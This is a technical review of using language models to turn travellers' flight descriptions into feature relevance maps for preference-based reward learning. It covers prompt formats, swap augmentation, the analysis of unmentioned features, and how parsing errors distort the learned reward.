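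*Divide, Cache, Conquer* (Langner, Eliasz and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on 24 labels for emotions and other reactions to Polish texts. They trained small models either to answer one yes/no question per label or to return a single JSON object with all the labels. Both formats worked about equally well on labels the models had seen in training. Yes/no questions worked better on new labels when the model had no training on the task, which is closer to a parser's situation when it gets a new feature list. But the model in that comparison had only about a billion parameters, so the advantage may not hold for GPT-4 or its successors.

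The choice may also affect which errors occur. In *Are Multimodal Large Language Models Good Annotators for Image Tagging?* (2026), a model tagged images either by picking from a list or by answering a yes/no question for each tag. The two formats differed in precision and recall, meaning how often the model added wrong tags and how often it missed right ones. More careful wording substantially improved both. When the model could answer freely, it often gave tags that were not on the list, which is a good reason to name the allowed features in the prompt.

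Asking about each feature separately takes less computation than the number of questions suggests. If each prompt begins with the instructions and the description and ends with the feature, the software can process the shared beginning once and reuse it for every question. With only eight features, asking about them all in a single call still seems the better default, because the model can keep its answers consistent and the likely loss of accuracy is small.

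### Reasoning and output format

Written reasoning should help when a description refers to a feature indirectly. For example, "long length of stops" does not contain the name of any flight feature. A strict output format is meant to ensure that the program can read the answer, but it can conflict with written reasoning because a model allowed to write only JSON has no place to write out its reasoning.

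The effect of requiring a structured output format depends on the difficulty of the task. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, gave language models maths problems and had them either reason freely or put all their work into JSON fields. On easy problems, GPT-4o got 90% right with free reasoning and 92% with JSON. On hard ones, its accuracy dropped from 56% to 44%. The strictest format, tested on the smaller GPT-4o-mini, required the model to answer through a function call, so in practice it wrote only the arguments for a program. Its accuracy on hard problems was 10%, compared with 60% for free reasoning. When models reasoned freely first and converted the result to JSON afterwards, they recovered most or all of the lost accuracy.

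Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) reached a similar conclusion after testing ten models in *The Format Tax*. All six models with downloadable weights did worse on average when they used a structured format. The formatting instructions caused most of the loss, and software that blocks invalid output caused much less. Without such software, three of the four commercial models did almost as well with a structured format as without one.

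The two studies report different results for Claude Haiku 4.5, one of these commercial models. Lee and colleagues found no loss on maths problems, but in Fan's tests its accuracy on hard problems fell from 89% to 53%. Fan attributes most of that drop to answers that ran out of space. The JSON in those tests had fields for the approach, every step and a check of the result, so it was much longer than a map of eight entries.

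Interpreting a sentence about flights is much easier than competition maths, so asking for JSON probably does little harm. Letting the model reason before it writes the JSON, as in Masked IRL, is still a sensible precaution. Models that reason in a hidden scratchpad get the same benefit even when their visible answer must be pure JSON. But reasoning does not rule out mistakes. In LGA, GPT-4 reasoned before every answer, yet it rejected V for the command to bring the letter that comes earliest in the alphabet. According to the prompt, a scene might contain only some of the objects, so V would be the right choice if it were the only letter there.

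The output should label each 0 or 1 with its feature's name, so that people can spot errors. Hwang and colleagues illustrate the output of Masked IRL with a sample map, printed next to two example commands, one of which is "Stay close to the table surface". The sample marks the gripper's x and y positions but not its height, which the robot needs to follow that command. The sample may be meant only to show the format, but such an error is easy to miss in a bare list like [1,1,0].

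### Context

The words alone do not always show which features matter. A driver who says "Watch out for that thing" could mean a cone, a puddle or another car, but the change in each feature shows what the driver steered away from. When Abi Nader and colleagues left these changes and the current weights out of the prompts, GPT-4o could not identify what vague remarks referred to, and the learned weights were considerably less accurate. They removed the information from both calls, so the test does not show how much of the lost accuracy was due to worse maps.

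Another of their results suggests that the maps were stable across different wordings when the language model had the context. They tried six remarks, ranging from "Be careful" to "Steer clear of the cone", with a version of the system that used only the 0s and 1s from the language model. The error in the learned weights was 0.3870 for "Be careful" and 0.3687 for the other five, so GPT-4o probably returned the same maps for those five. In their user study, context also helped the system draw the right conclusion when a participant said "coin" instead of "cone".

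A model may mark every feature that changed as relevant, even if most of the changes were side effects. To guard against this, the QuickLAP prompt states that a feature with a large change may still be irrelevant. For flights, the equivalent context would be the flights on offer and the one the traveller chose. A similar warning would be useful there because any two flights differ in several ways. Context can also include what a system has already learned about someone. In *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (2024), which extends LGA, the language model receives an inferred preference such as "avoid electronics".

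### Temperature and repeated answers

A low temperature makes a parser more likely to return the same map each time it is given the same description, but it does not make the map correct. Not every model allows a low temperature. Pipal and colleagues ran six of their models at temperature 0, but OpenAI fixes the temperature of GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano at 1.

Another option is to run the prompt several times and take a majority vote on each entry. If each run gets an entry wrong 10% of the time, and the errors are independent, at least two of three runs will be wrong only 2.8% of the time. But voting probably won't help if the model misunderstands "longest stop", because it is likely to make the same mistake in every run.

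Langner and colleagues labeled their training texts by majority vote over three runs of DeepSeek-V3. They measured agreement with a score from 0 to 1 that ignores labels that neither side marked as present. Agreement averaged 0.93 between runs, and the voted labels had an agreement of 0.82 and 0.80 with two human annotators. Voting can only remove errors on which the runs differ, so adding more runs would leave most of the disagreement with people. Some of that disagreement is also subjective, since the two annotators' agreement with each other was only 0.79.

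None of the four prompt designs includes a vote, but Hwang and colleagues repeated their test of the maps five times. The results varied little between runs when the instructions were clear.

### An example prompt for flights

The following example prompt combines the choices that the evidence supports best for the flight task, but no study has tested it. The program replaces the word in curly brackets with what the traveller wrote.

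```
A traveller has described what they want in a flight.
Decide which of the features below matter to them.

Features
arrival_before_meeting: hours between the flight's arrival and the
  traveller's meeting
american: 1 if the airline is American, otherwise 0
delta: 1 if the airline is Delta, otherwise 0
jetblue: 1 if the airline is JetBlue, otherwise 0
southwest: 1 if the airline is Southwest, otherwise 0
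longest_stop: length of the longest stop on the way
number_of_stops: how many stops the flight makes
price: price of the ticket

Rules
- Mark a feature 1 if a higher or lower value would make a flight
  better or worse for this traveller.
- Mark a feature 0 if the traveller says it does not matter, or if
  the description does not refer to it.
- Mark an airline 1 only if the traveller singles it out as one
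  they like or dislike.
- Do not mark a feature 1 just because the description uses it to
  identify a particular flight.
- Go by this description, not by what most travellers want.

Description: "{description}"

Go through the features in order. For each one, quote the words that
refer to it, or write "none", and explain in one sentence whether it
matters. Then write a last line that contains only a JSON object with
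the eight feature names as keys and 0 or 1 as values.
```

Take the description "american or delta prefered. more stops good, but long length of stops bad". A correct answer would go through the features as follows:

| Feature | Words that refer to it | Explanation | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| arrival_before_meeting | none | Nothing refers to the arrival time. | 0 |
| american | "american or delta prefered" | The traveller likes American. | 1 |
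| delta | "american or delta prefered" | The traveller likes Delta. | 1 |
| jetblue | none | The traveller does not single out JetBlue. | 0 |
| southwest | none | The traveller does not single out Southwest. | 0 |
| longest_stop | "long length of stops bad" | Long stops make a flight worse. | 1 |
| number_of_stops | "more stops good" | Extra stops make a flight better. | 1 |
| price | none | Nothing refers to the price. | 0 |

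The last line would then be:

```
{"arrival_before_meeting": 0, "american": 1, "delta": 1, "jetblue": 0,
 "southwest": 0, "longest_stop": 1, "number_of_stops": 1, "price": 0}
```

The program reads this object, checks that it contains exactly the eight names with a 0 or 1 for each, and puts the values in order as (0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0). If the check fails, the program can run the prompt again.

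This description shows why the prompt includes several of its rules. The definition of longest_stop helps the model match that feature to "length of stops". The rule about what most travellers want should keep the model from treating "more stops good" as a mistake, and from adding price because nearly everyone cares about it. Without the airline rule, the model could reasonably mark all four airlines, since liking two of them amounts to disliking the other two. The instruction to give 0 to features the description does not refer to follows Peng and colleagues.

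### Maps that people make or correct

People can also fill in the map themselves or check the one the model made. In Peng and colleagues' study of LGA, 18 people did both, and they were faster when they corrected GPT-4's answers. They received the same kind of commands as GPT-4, along with pictures of the object types, colours and textures that GPT-4 did not have. Half of them, chosen at random, filled in the map themselves first, and the other half corrected GPT-4's answers first, because people who see a command for the second time have already worked out the answer.

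GPT-4's answers contained real errors, such as the missing swirl patterns. But the answer key the researchers wrote for their tests was also imperfect. For a command about consonants, it left out the letter T, which GPT-4 had included.

The researchers then tested how well robots performed with each kind of map. They generated training scenes by picking target objects and colours at random from the map's entries marked yes, so an omitted colour never appeared in training. They also used the map to replace the ordinary camera image with one in which the pixels of relevant objects were 1 and all other pixels were 0. Each robot learned to imitate between 10 and 50 demonstrations and was then tested on 20 scenes based on the researchers' answer key.

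Like the maps that people typed, GPT-4's maps led to more successes than ordinary imitation, whatever the number of demonstrations. Robots trained on GPT-4's uncorrected maps did about as well as those trained on the corrected ones, perhaps because a few wrong colours out of 81 hardly change the practice scenes. Correction could matter more in a flight map, which has only eight entries. The researchers recommend human correction for high-stakes decisions and for personal preferences.

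In further tests, robots using GPT-4's maps did better than robots trained by ordinary imitation when the target had a new colour or the scene contained an extra object. They could also follow "Bring me a fruit" after training only on commands for tomatoes and apples, because GPT-4 identified which objects were fruit. A real four-legged robot using the method needed only one demonstration of each task to learn to fetch fruit and throw away drinks. Most failures came from the software that names the objects in camera images.

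People who correct a model's answers may accept mistakes they would not have made themselves. Langner and colleagues checked for this with two annotators, who corrected DeepSeek-V3's labels for 40 texts and later labelled texts without seeing the model's answers. Without those answers, the annotators agreed only slightly less with the model and with each other, so its suggestions do not seem to have swayed them much. Working this way also took them about 50% longer, and the researchers chose correction for the remaining 160 texts.

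## Treating unmentioned features as irrelevant

A traveller who writes "i want the longest stop and the fewest number of stops" doesn't mention the other six flight features. Peng and colleagues treat those six as irrelevant to the traveller's preference. They argue that when people explain a preference to someone who wants to learn it, they name the features that matter, which implicitly reveals the ones that don't. For example, someone who says they picked a mushroom for its colour and shape presumably doesn't care about its weight.

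The argument comes from pragmatics, the study of what speakers convey beyond the literal meaning of their words. *How to talk so AI will learn* explains it with a standard example. Alice says she ate some of the cookies, which is literally true even if she ate them all. But in that case "all" would have been more precise, so her listener concludes that some are left. Similarly, if price had mattered to the traveller, they would have mentioned it. This only works if the traveller is trying to be informative, thought of the price, and had room to mention it.

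Peng and colleagues treat every feature that a description leaves out as irrelevant and give it a 0. They apply this as a fixed rule and don't model how a speaker chooses words. They could have asked people directly which features are irrelevant, but decided that the question would be redundant and the list could be long.

### Making new comparisons by swapping values

In swap augmentation, a program uses the 0s to create comparisons that nobody made. In Peng and colleagues' example, each option has two features, and a person prefers (0, 1) to (10, 2) because of the first feature, which might be how poisonous a mushroom is. The program swaps the values of the second feature and keeps the label, so it adds the comparison "(0, 2) is preferred to (10, 1)" to the training data. The person never saw these two mushrooms, but if the second feature is irrelevant, they would make the same choice.

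When the options differ in k unmentioned features, the program makes a new comparison for every combination of swaps. It can swap or keep each feature, which gives 2^k arrangements including the original, so there are 2^k − 1 new comparisons.

In the first example, the traveller chose flight A over flight B and mentioned only the stops. The flights differ in four unmentioned features (arrival time, Delta, JetBlue and price), so this one choice yields 15 new comparisons. The table shows the original comparison and three of the new ones. Each flight keeps the same longest stop and number of stops in every comparison.

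| Values exchanged | Recorded as chosen | Recorded as rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | Delta, price 0.7, arrival 0.6 | JetBlue, price 0.2, arrival 0.3 |
| Price | Delta, price 0.2, arrival 0.6 | JetBlue, price 0.7, arrival 0.3 |
| Delta and JetBlue | JetBlue, price 0.7, arrival 0.6 | Delta, price 0.2, arrival 0.3 |
| Delta only | No airline, price 0.7, arrival 0.6 | Delta and JetBlue at once, price 0.2, arrival 0.3 |

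The last row contains flights that can't exist. A linear reward can still score them, but a developer who wants only possible flights could swap the airline entries together. That leaves three things to swap, which gives seven new comparisons.

Peng and colleagues distinguish two ways to interpret an unmentioned feature. It may be irrelevant in general, in which case the program can give it any possible value in either option, or irrelevant only in this comparison, in which case the program can only swap the two values the person saw. They chose the narrower interpretation because it is more cautious, and did not test the other. The choice greatly affects the amount of data. If mushrooms have six features with three possible values each, a person who names one feature leaves five unmentioned. The general interpretation then turns one comparison into 9⁵ = 59,049, while swapping the observed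 values gives at most 32, including the original.

The narrower reading is also safer when a feature goes unmentioned because the options barely differ on it. A traveller choosing between a $210 flight and a $215 flight has no reason to mention price. Swapping those two prices is harmless, but inventing a $600 fare for the chosen flight could reverse the traveller's preference.

The listeners in *How to talk so AI will learn* face a similar choice. A listener that assumes the speaker cares only about the current patch of mushrooms generalises cautiously, and one that assumes a longer horizon generalises more broadly. They earned 0.83 and 0.91 per future mushroom, respectively. The pragmatic listener, which infers the speaker's horizon from the advice, earned more than either. A parser could similarly treat silence about other features as more informative after "more stops good" than after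 "i like the flight that is $64".

### What swapping does to a linear reward

Peng and colleagues do not analyse swap augmentation mathematically. The results in this subsection follow from the linear reward and the Bradley-Terry loss and are not findings of their study.

Let Δᵢ be the chosen option's value of feature i minus the rejected option's value. Let m be the advantage that the named features give the chosen option, which is the sum of wᵢΔᵢ over those features. Exchanging the values of a feature reverses the sign of its Δᵢ, so the 2^k comparisons have these differences in reward, one for each choice of signs:

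m ± w₁Δ₁ ± w₂Δ₂ ± … ± wₖΔₖ

The labels are all correct if every one of these differences is positive under the person's true weights. The smallest difference has a minus sign in front of every positive term and a plus sign in front of every negative one, so the condition is:

m > Σ |wᵢΔᵢ|, summed over the unmentioned features

Suppose the traveller also likes Delta (weight 1) and dislikes high prices (weight −1), but mentions only the stops. The stops give flight A an advantage of 1.0, Delta adds 1.0, and the higher price subtracts 0.5, so the traveller prefers A by 1.5. If the program swaps the airlines, A's advantage becomes 1.0 − 1.0 − 0.5 = −0.5, and the traveller would choose the other flight. The program still records A as chosen. The condition fails because the effects of the unmentioned features total 1.5 in absolute value, more than the 1.0 from the stops, and 4 of the 16 labels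 are wrong.

Training will also favour a weight of zero for every unmentioned feature that differs, because this gives the lowest comparison loss whatever the weights on the named features are. The function −log σ(z) is convex, so its average at two points is never lower than its value halfway between them. For every comparison with a difference of m + u, where u is the total from the unmentioned features, there is another with a difference of m − u. Their average loss is therefore at least the loss at m, and equals it only if u is zero. If the same map applies to every comparison, this result holds for the whole dataset.

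This removes the ambiguity about Delta in the single choice. On the original choice, the reward that counts only Delta has the same loss as the true weights, 0.31. After augmentation, it gets half of the 16 comparisons wrong and its average loss rises to 0.81, while the loss of the true weights stays at 0.31. Even a reward of zero for every flight has a lower loss than the Delta reward, at 0.69.

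Without swaps, the first step of training changed the weights on Delta and JetBlue more than any others. With swaps, half of the comparisons raise Delta's weight and half lower it by the same amount, so it doesn't change. If a linear model starts with all weights at zero, swaps keep the weights of the unmentioned features at zero throughout training.

The learned weights can be wrong even when every label is right. Suppose the traveller likes low prices but has no view on airlines. Price now contributes 0.5, less than the 1.0 from stops, so all 16 labels are right. Training still drives the weight on price to zero, because the training data contain the same choice whether or not the prices are exchanged. Under the true weights, the traveller would choose A 62% of the time at the original prices and 82% of the time with the prices exchanged. The learned reward therefore assigns the same value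 to two flights that have the same stops but very different prices.

A linear reward also removes much of the caution in the narrower reading. It applies a single price weight to every flight, so it can't treat price as irrelevant in one comparison and relevant in another. Some of the caution remains, because the pull on that weight towards zero grows roughly with the square of the price difference. If the price scale from 0 to 1 covers $400, a $5 difference pulls about 1,600 times less than a $200 difference. A few comparisons in which the traveller mentions price would easily outweigh the pull from a $5 difference.

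Some people ignore a feature in one comparison and use it in the next. A traveller might disregard price differences under $30 and otherwise put price first. Offered flights at $200 with a three-hour stop, $220 with a two-hour stop and $240 with a one-hour stop, they prefer the $220 flight to the $200 one and the $240 flight to the $220 one, because the stops are shorter. But they prefer the $200 flight to the $240 one, because the price difference is now $40. No reward function can reproduce this cycle of preferences, with or without swaps.

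Swapping also makes some comparisons count more than others. Once the weights on unmentioned features are zero, all 2^k versions of a comparison have the same loss, so the original choice in effect counts 2^k times. A choice between flights that differ in four unmentioned features has four times the influence of one between flights that differ in two, although it may carry no more information about the traveller. Dividing each comparison's loss by 2^k would correct this.

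### Adding questions about single features

Swap augmentation is half of Peng and colleagues' method. The other half consists of the questions about single features, such as which of two mushrooms has the better size. If r is linear, the loss for these answers is:

feature loss = −Σⱼ log σ(wⱼ · (preferred value of j − other value of j))

It has the same form as the ordinary comparison loss but treats each feature as though it were the whole option. The full training loss combines the two:

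loss = (1 − β) · comparison loss + β · feature loss

β, which lies between 0 and 1, sets how much the feature answers count. Peng and colleagues tried several values and found that 0.5 consistently worked best. Their reward model has a separate linear predictor for each feature and a final layer that combines the predictors' outputs, so the overall reward stays linear.

The answers show the direction of a preference but not its strength. If the traveller prefers a longest stop of 0.9 to one of 0.4, a weight of 1 has a loss of 0.47 and a weight of −1 has a loss of 0.97, so the positive weight fits better. But the traveller would give the same answer whether the true weight was 0.5 or 1. The sizes of the weights have to come from comparisons of whole flights, which show what the traveller will give up for a longer stop.

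In Peng and colleagues' notation, one value of a feature must be either better or worse than the other, so a traveller who doesn't care about the arrival time has no correct answer to give when asked about it. A developer can also use a relevance map to leave out questions about irrelevant features.

### Tests with simulated mushrooms

Peng and colleagues first tested the method with perfect answers, which a program generated from known rewards. Each mushroom had a texture, colour, shape, height, weight and smell, with three possible values for each. They made two rewards in which one feature mattered, two in which three mattered and two in which all six mattered, and compared four ways of learning them:

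| Method | Compares whole mushrooms | Compares features | Swaps unmentioned features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary comparisons | Yes | No | No |
| Feature preferences | Yes | Yes | No |
| Pragmatic comparisons | Yes | No | Yes |
| Pragmatic feature preferences | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The full method, pragmatic feature preferences, needed the fewest comparisons to reach an accurate reward, and ordinary comparisons did worst. Removing either the feature questions or the swaps made the results slightly worse, and both helped most when there were few comparisons. Peng and colleagues plot these results as learning curves and do not give accuracy figures in the text.

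The advantage was largest when few features mattered, as expected from the number of possible swaps. If every feature value is equally likely, two random mushrooms have the same value of a given feature a third of the time. Each comparison then yields an average of 12 new ones with one relevant feature and 3.6 with three.

With six relevant features, a correct map has no 0s, so there is nothing to swap. Yet Peng and colleagues say that pragmatic comparisons contributed meaningfully for all three kinds of reward. Chance differences between training runs might explain a gain in the six-feature case. Or some of the six weights might have been zero, since the researchers drew weights from a list that includes zero.

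Counting comparisons overstates the efficiency of the methods that ask about features. A person who compares two mushrooms overall and on each of six features gives seven answers, while an ordinary comparison takes one. Whether the method saves people any effort depends on how hard the extra questions are, which the simulations can't measure.

Peng and colleagues score a learned reward by the probability it assigns to the truly best option, which also leaves some doubt about the size of the gains. This probability rises when the reward ranks the options better, but also when all the weights get larger. If the reward puts the best of two options ahead by 1.0, tripling every weight raises that option's probability from 73% to 95% without changing the choice. Larger weights in the right direction always fit error-free feature answers better, and swaps give the learner more training examples,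 so the answers and the swaps could both raise the score in this way. Reporting how often each reward picked the best mushroom would have ruled this out.

### Tests with real flight descriptions

The flight test replaced the perfect maps with maps that GPT-4 made from people's descriptions. Peng and colleagues drew 20 rewards and their descriptions at random from Lin and colleagues' dataset. Each set of three flights became two comparisons. The preference labels were still simulated from the known weights. Peng and colleagues trained each reward model five times with different random seeds.

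The full method again learned a more accurate reward than the baseline, which used ordinary comparisons, and it needed fewer comparisons to do so. This is the main evidence that maps parsed from ordinary language can be good enough for reward learning. It is weaker than it looks because the full method, unlike the baseline, gets simulated answers about individual features as well as the descriptions. Those answers reveal the signs of the weights and could account for much or even all of the improvement. Peng and colleagues report no flight results for feature preferences without swaps or for swaps without feature preferences, though they tested both on mushrooms.

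They also don't report how accurate GPT-4's maps were, although they knew the true weights and could have checked. They didn't train a model with an oracle map, so the test can't show how much better the reward would have been with perfect parsing. The five seeds show how much the results vary between training runs, but the test still covers only 20 rewards.

The assumption that unmentioned features are irrelevant also fits the flight rewards poorly. Peng and colleagues expect real preferences to depend on a few features, but most of the eight features matter in a typical flight reward. Even a perfect map would contain only 1.6 zeros on average, which leaves little to swap. Many of the 0s in the actual maps must therefore be features that matter but that users left out. The method may still do well because these features tend to have smaller weights.

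This mismatch comes partly from the random weights. A real traveller may care about only three features and name all three, in which case an unmentioned feature would be more likely to be irrelevant than in this test. But they also have no list of weights, and may forget a feature that only becomes important when they see a bad flight.

### The study with 36 people

Peng and colleagues then had 36 people answer the mushroom questions, in three groups of 12. One group made ordinary comparisons, one also compared features, and one also described in words what mattered. Each person answered 30 queries, five for each of the six rewards from the simulations, and then rated the experience from 1 to 7.

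As in the simulations, the full method produced the best reward models from these answers, especially when few features mattered. The table shows the more surprising results on effort, comparing each of the other two groups with the group that made ordinary comparisons.

| Measure | Feature questions | Feature questions and descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Found it harder to describe preferences | Yes (p = 0.02) | No significant difference (p = 0.43) |
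| Felt more frustrated | Yes (p = 0.01) | No significant difference (p = 0.19) |
| Took longer | Yes (p = 0.03) | No significant difference (p = 0.41) |

Neither group differed significantly from the ordinary-comparison group in how accurately people felt they could communicate the best mushroom.

It is odd that adding a description to the feature questions makes the task easier. Peng and colleagues suggest that describing the important features is more natural than giving feedback on all of them. That explanation would make sense if people in the description group could skip the features they hadn't named.

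The study gives good evidence that comparing every feature is a burden. It gives weaker evidence that the full method is not, because a difference can easily go undetected with 12 people per group. A one-tailed test of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about one standard deviation or larger. (Peng and colleagues list 11 degrees of freedom for their tests, where two independent groups of 12 would normally give 22. Correcting this would not change which results in the table are significant.)

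The participants were also describing preferences that weren't their own. The researchers taught them to read each reward and had them practise calculating a mushroom's score. Someone who can see that smell doesn't affect the score will leave it out of the description, and will probably mention colour if they can see that it does. The results show that people can put a known reward into words. They are much weaker evidence about whether people mention every relevant feature when they have to work out their own preferences.

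Peng and colleagues also acknowledge that their method assumes a program can match people's words to the right features, which is hard when descriptions are ambiguous. They note that swapping requires features that can change independently. A program can easily swap two prices, but swapping the toxicity of two chatbot answers would mean rewriting both.

### Weaker readings of silence

Lin and colleagues, who collected the flight descriptions, are more cautious about treating unmentioned features as irrelevant. After a remark like "jetblue one", their model still allows for a preference for cheap flights, whereas swap augmentation would push the weight on price to zero.

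The driving study by Basu and colleagues also implies a weaker reading of unmentioned features, because naming the feature most responsible for a choice shows only that the others contributed less. If the traveller names the longest stop, which contributes 0.5 to the choice of A over B, then price must contribute less than 0.5. The prices differ by 0.5, so a price weight of −0.5, 0 or 0.5 would fit, but a 0 for price in a relevance map allows only a weight of 0.

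Sumers and colleagues went further than Peng and colleagues. Their pragmatic learner in effect treated a failure to mention a feature as criticism of it. After each message, it made a second update with a sentiment of −30, which lowered the weights of the unmentioned features. A message such as "pink circles" therefore made the robot less likely to collect anything else. This is reasonable when a teacher is pointing out which objects to collect, but it would be wrong to conclude that a traveller dislikes Delta just because they never mention it.

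All of these readings rely to some extent on people choosing their words to inform the learner. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, studied what happens when that assumption is wrong. In one of their examples, a robot watches someone walk to a goal and has to work out whether walking on the grass is allowed. If both grass and pavement are allowed, a person who isn't trying to teach is equally likely to take either, while a person who is teaching would always take the grass to show that it is allowed.

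Suppose the person takes the pavement, and the robot initially considered both possibilities equally likely. A literal robot, which assumes that the person isn't teaching, now puts the chance that grass is allowed at one in three. A pedagogic robot, which assumes that they are teaching, puts it at zero. The pedagogic robot has drawn a firm conclusion from something the person didn't do, much as marking a feature 0 in a relevance map means drawing one from something the traveller didn't say.

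Milli and Dragan proved that mistakes in the two directions are not equally costly. When the person and the robot share a goal, the results rank as follows:

teaching person, pedagogic robot ≥ teaching person, literal robot ≥ non-teaching person, literal robot ≥ non-teaching person, pedagogic robot

The proof takes three steps. First, the pedagogic robot is by definition the best partner for a person who is teaching, so it does at least as well with that person as the literal robot does. Second, the literal robot does at least as well with a person who is teaching as with one who isn't, since that is the purpose of teaching. Third, the literal robot is the best partner for a person who isn't teaching, so it does at least as well with that person as the pedagogic robot does. A robot that is wrong about the person therefore does at least as well by mistakenly reading them literally as by mistakenly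 assuming they are teaching.

Milli and Dragan then tested the robots on recorded demonstrations from 60 people, who moved through a grid in which tiles of three colours could be safe or lose them points. Some people played only for their own score, and others knew that a learner would watch them. The pedagogic robot did significantly worse with people who weren't teaching than the literal robot did with people who were. Even with people who were trying to teach, the pedagogic robot did slightly worse than the literal one, though not significantly. Milli and Dragan explain this by suggesting that people vary in how much they teach. Having the robot estimate how much each person was teaching made no difference.

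These were demonstrations, and people may be more deliberate about what they put into words. In *How to talk so AI will learn*, the pragmatic listener outperformed the literal one mainly on instructions, so the study offers little evidence that a learner benefits from interpreting what descriptions leave out.

Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) give the most direct comparison of a strict and a looser reading in a robotics paper, *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*. They trained reward models on comparisons that each came with a short reason, such as "the cube is larger". Their method, ReCouPLe, uses a language model to turn the reason into a vector instead of relying on a feature list. It then splits the reward for each robot path into a part that follows from the stated reason and a remainder. The strict version trains the remainder to be equal for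 the two paths, so unstated reasons don't affect the preference. The looser version lets the remainder differ, but encourages the stated reason to account for more of the preference.

The researchers built misleading patterns into the training data. In one set of tasks, the robot had to handle the larger of two cubes, and within each task the larger cube was always the same colour. In another set, the background colour indicated which path was better. They then reversed the colours and measured how often each reward model still preferred the right path.

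| Test after reversing the colours | No reasons | Strict version | Looser version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the larger cube, without camera images | 60.0% | 82.0% | 63.3% |
| Pick up the larger cube, with camera images | 16.7% | 70.7% | 43.3% |
| Push an object | 36.7% | 71.3% | 79.3% |
| Push an object around a wall | 22.7% | 76.0% | 90.0% |

The strict version did better with the cubes, where size was the reason for every choice, while the looser version did better in the pushing tasks, where a program picked one of four or five reasons for each comparison and the others could also have influenced the choice. Reasons were useful even when only a quarter of the comparisons had one, and the strict version still got 78.3% right in the cube test without images.

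Hwang and colleagues also tested an adaptation of Peng and colleagues' method, which scored 62.0% and 29.0% in the two cube tests. It adds a loss for the stated reason, similar to the feature loss, but does not swap any values, so its modest results are weak evidence about swap augmentation. The difference between the strict and looser versions is more relevant to the flight data. About six features influence each flight choice and the description mentions only a few of them, so the flight task is more like the pushing tasks than the cube tests.

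## How parsing errors change the learned reward

A relevance map can be wrong because the language model misread the description or because the description left something out. The reward model trains on the same 0s and 1s in both cases, so the source of the error doesn't affect the learned reward. The direction of the error matters a great deal, because under swap augmentation a false 0 does lasting damage, while a false 1 mostly slows learning.

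### Five kinds of error

| Error | Example | What is wrong with the map |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | A traveller writes "i prefer delta if affordable", and the parser marks only Delta. | Price has a 0 and should have a 1. |
| False inclusion | A traveller writes "i like the flight that is $64" only to identify the flight, and the parser marks price. | Price has a 1 and should have a 0. |
| Wrong feature | A traveller asks for "a short trip", meaning no long waits at airports, and the parser marks the number of stops. | The longest stop has a 0 and should have a 1. The number of stops has a 1 and should have a 0. |
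| Incomplete description | A traveller writes "the cheaper the better" but also likes Delta, and the parser marks only price. | Delta has a 0 and should have a 1. |
| Malformed output | The parser returns seven entries instead of eight. | This depends on how the program repairs the output. |

Marking the wrong feature is both an omission and a false inclusion. In the "short trip" example, the traveller may also mean total travel time, in which case no entry in the map is right because the feature list doesn't contain it.

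Malformed output is the only error that a program can detect without knowing anything about the traveller, but a careless repair makes it worse. The correct map for "american or delta prefered. more stops good, but long length of stops bad" is (0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0). Suppose the parser drops the first 0 and the program adds a 0 at the end to restore the length. Every entry moves one place, so the map still marks American and the longest stop, but it wrongly marks arrival time and Southwest instead of Delta and the number of stops.

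If the parser keeps failing, the safest substitute is a map of eight 1s, which turns off swapping and leaves ordinary comparisons. With a map of eight 0s, training would drive every weight to zero, because one of the new comparisons would have every value swapped and so would repeat the original choice with the opposite label.

### The parser's mistakes and the speaker's

To separate the parser's errors from the speaker's, a researcher needs two reference maps: the oracle map, which comes from the true weights, and the map a careful human reader would make from the description alone. Differences between the parser's map and the reader's are parsing errors, while differences between the reader's map and the oracle map come from the speaker's description.

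The flight data contain true weights but no readers' maps. If Peng and colleagues had compared GPT-4's maps with the true weights, they would have counted every relevant feature that users left out as GPT-4's mistake. Users could leave out a large share of these features. An average of 6.4 features matter in this dataset, so even a flawless parser would find only about 62% of them from a description that names four.

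A speaker's silence is hard to interpret because indifference and inattention leave the same evidence. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, show this for people who demonstrate a task to a robot. In their model, a person demonstrates a path with this probability:

P(path) ∝ exp(Σᵢ cᵢwᵢxᵢ)

Here wᵢ is the weight of feature i, xᵢ is its total along the path, and cᵢ is the attention the person pays to it. Only the product cᵢwᵢ affects the demonstrations. If someone's paths pass a laptop at varying distances, the laptop may not matter to them (wᵢ = 0), or they may have been busy keeping the cup upright (cᵢ = 0). A traveller who doesn't mention price may not care about it or may not have thought of it.

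Economists face the same problem in discrete choice experiments, surveys that ask people to choose between options described by a few attributes. Some people ignore some of the attributes, and economists usually set the weight of an ignored attribute to zero, as a relevance map does. *Discrete choice analysis of health worker job preferences in Ethiopia* (Arora, Quaife and colleagues, 2022) tested this practice on 404 health workers. Each worker made seven choices between two jobs, with the option of keeping their current one. The jobs differed in six attributes, such as salary and workload, so there were 2⁶ = 64 possible relevance maps. A statistical model estimated from the choices how common each map was.

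The simpler version of the model assumed that everyone who considered an attribute gave it the same weight, so it tended to classify people with weak preferences as ignoring the attribute, giving them a weight of 0 instead of a small one. When the researchers let the weights vary between people, the model fitted the choices substantially better and estimated that fewer people ignored attributes.

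Even when someone says they ignored an attribute, it isn't safe to assign it a 0. *Attending to the reasons for attribute non-attendance in Choice Experiments* describes a survey that asked people why they had ignored certain attributes. Some had done so because the attribute didn't matter to them, but the paper concludes that giving all ignored attributes zero effect is inappropriate. A traveller who doesn't mention price gives much weaker evidence for a 0 than these respondents, who said they had ignored the attribute.

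### How an omission creates false labels

Suppose a traveller's true reward is −stops − 0.5 × price, with both features on a scale from 0 to 1, and the traveller prefers flight A to flight B. The feature map omits price, so the program swaps the two flights' prices and still labels A as preferred.

| Comparison | A (stops, price) | B (stops, price) | Reward of A | Reward of B | Truly better | Label |
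|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (0.4, 0.2) | (0.5, 0.9) | −0.50 | −0.95 | A | A |
| Prices exchanged | (0.4, 0.9) | (0.5, 0.2) | −0.85 | −0.60 | B | A |

The second label is false. A has slightly fewer stops, which raises its true reward by 0.1, but it now costs much more, which lowers it by 0.35. Across the two comparisons, the true reward has an average loss of 0.660. A reward that counts only stops has a loss of 0.644, so training favors it over the true reward.

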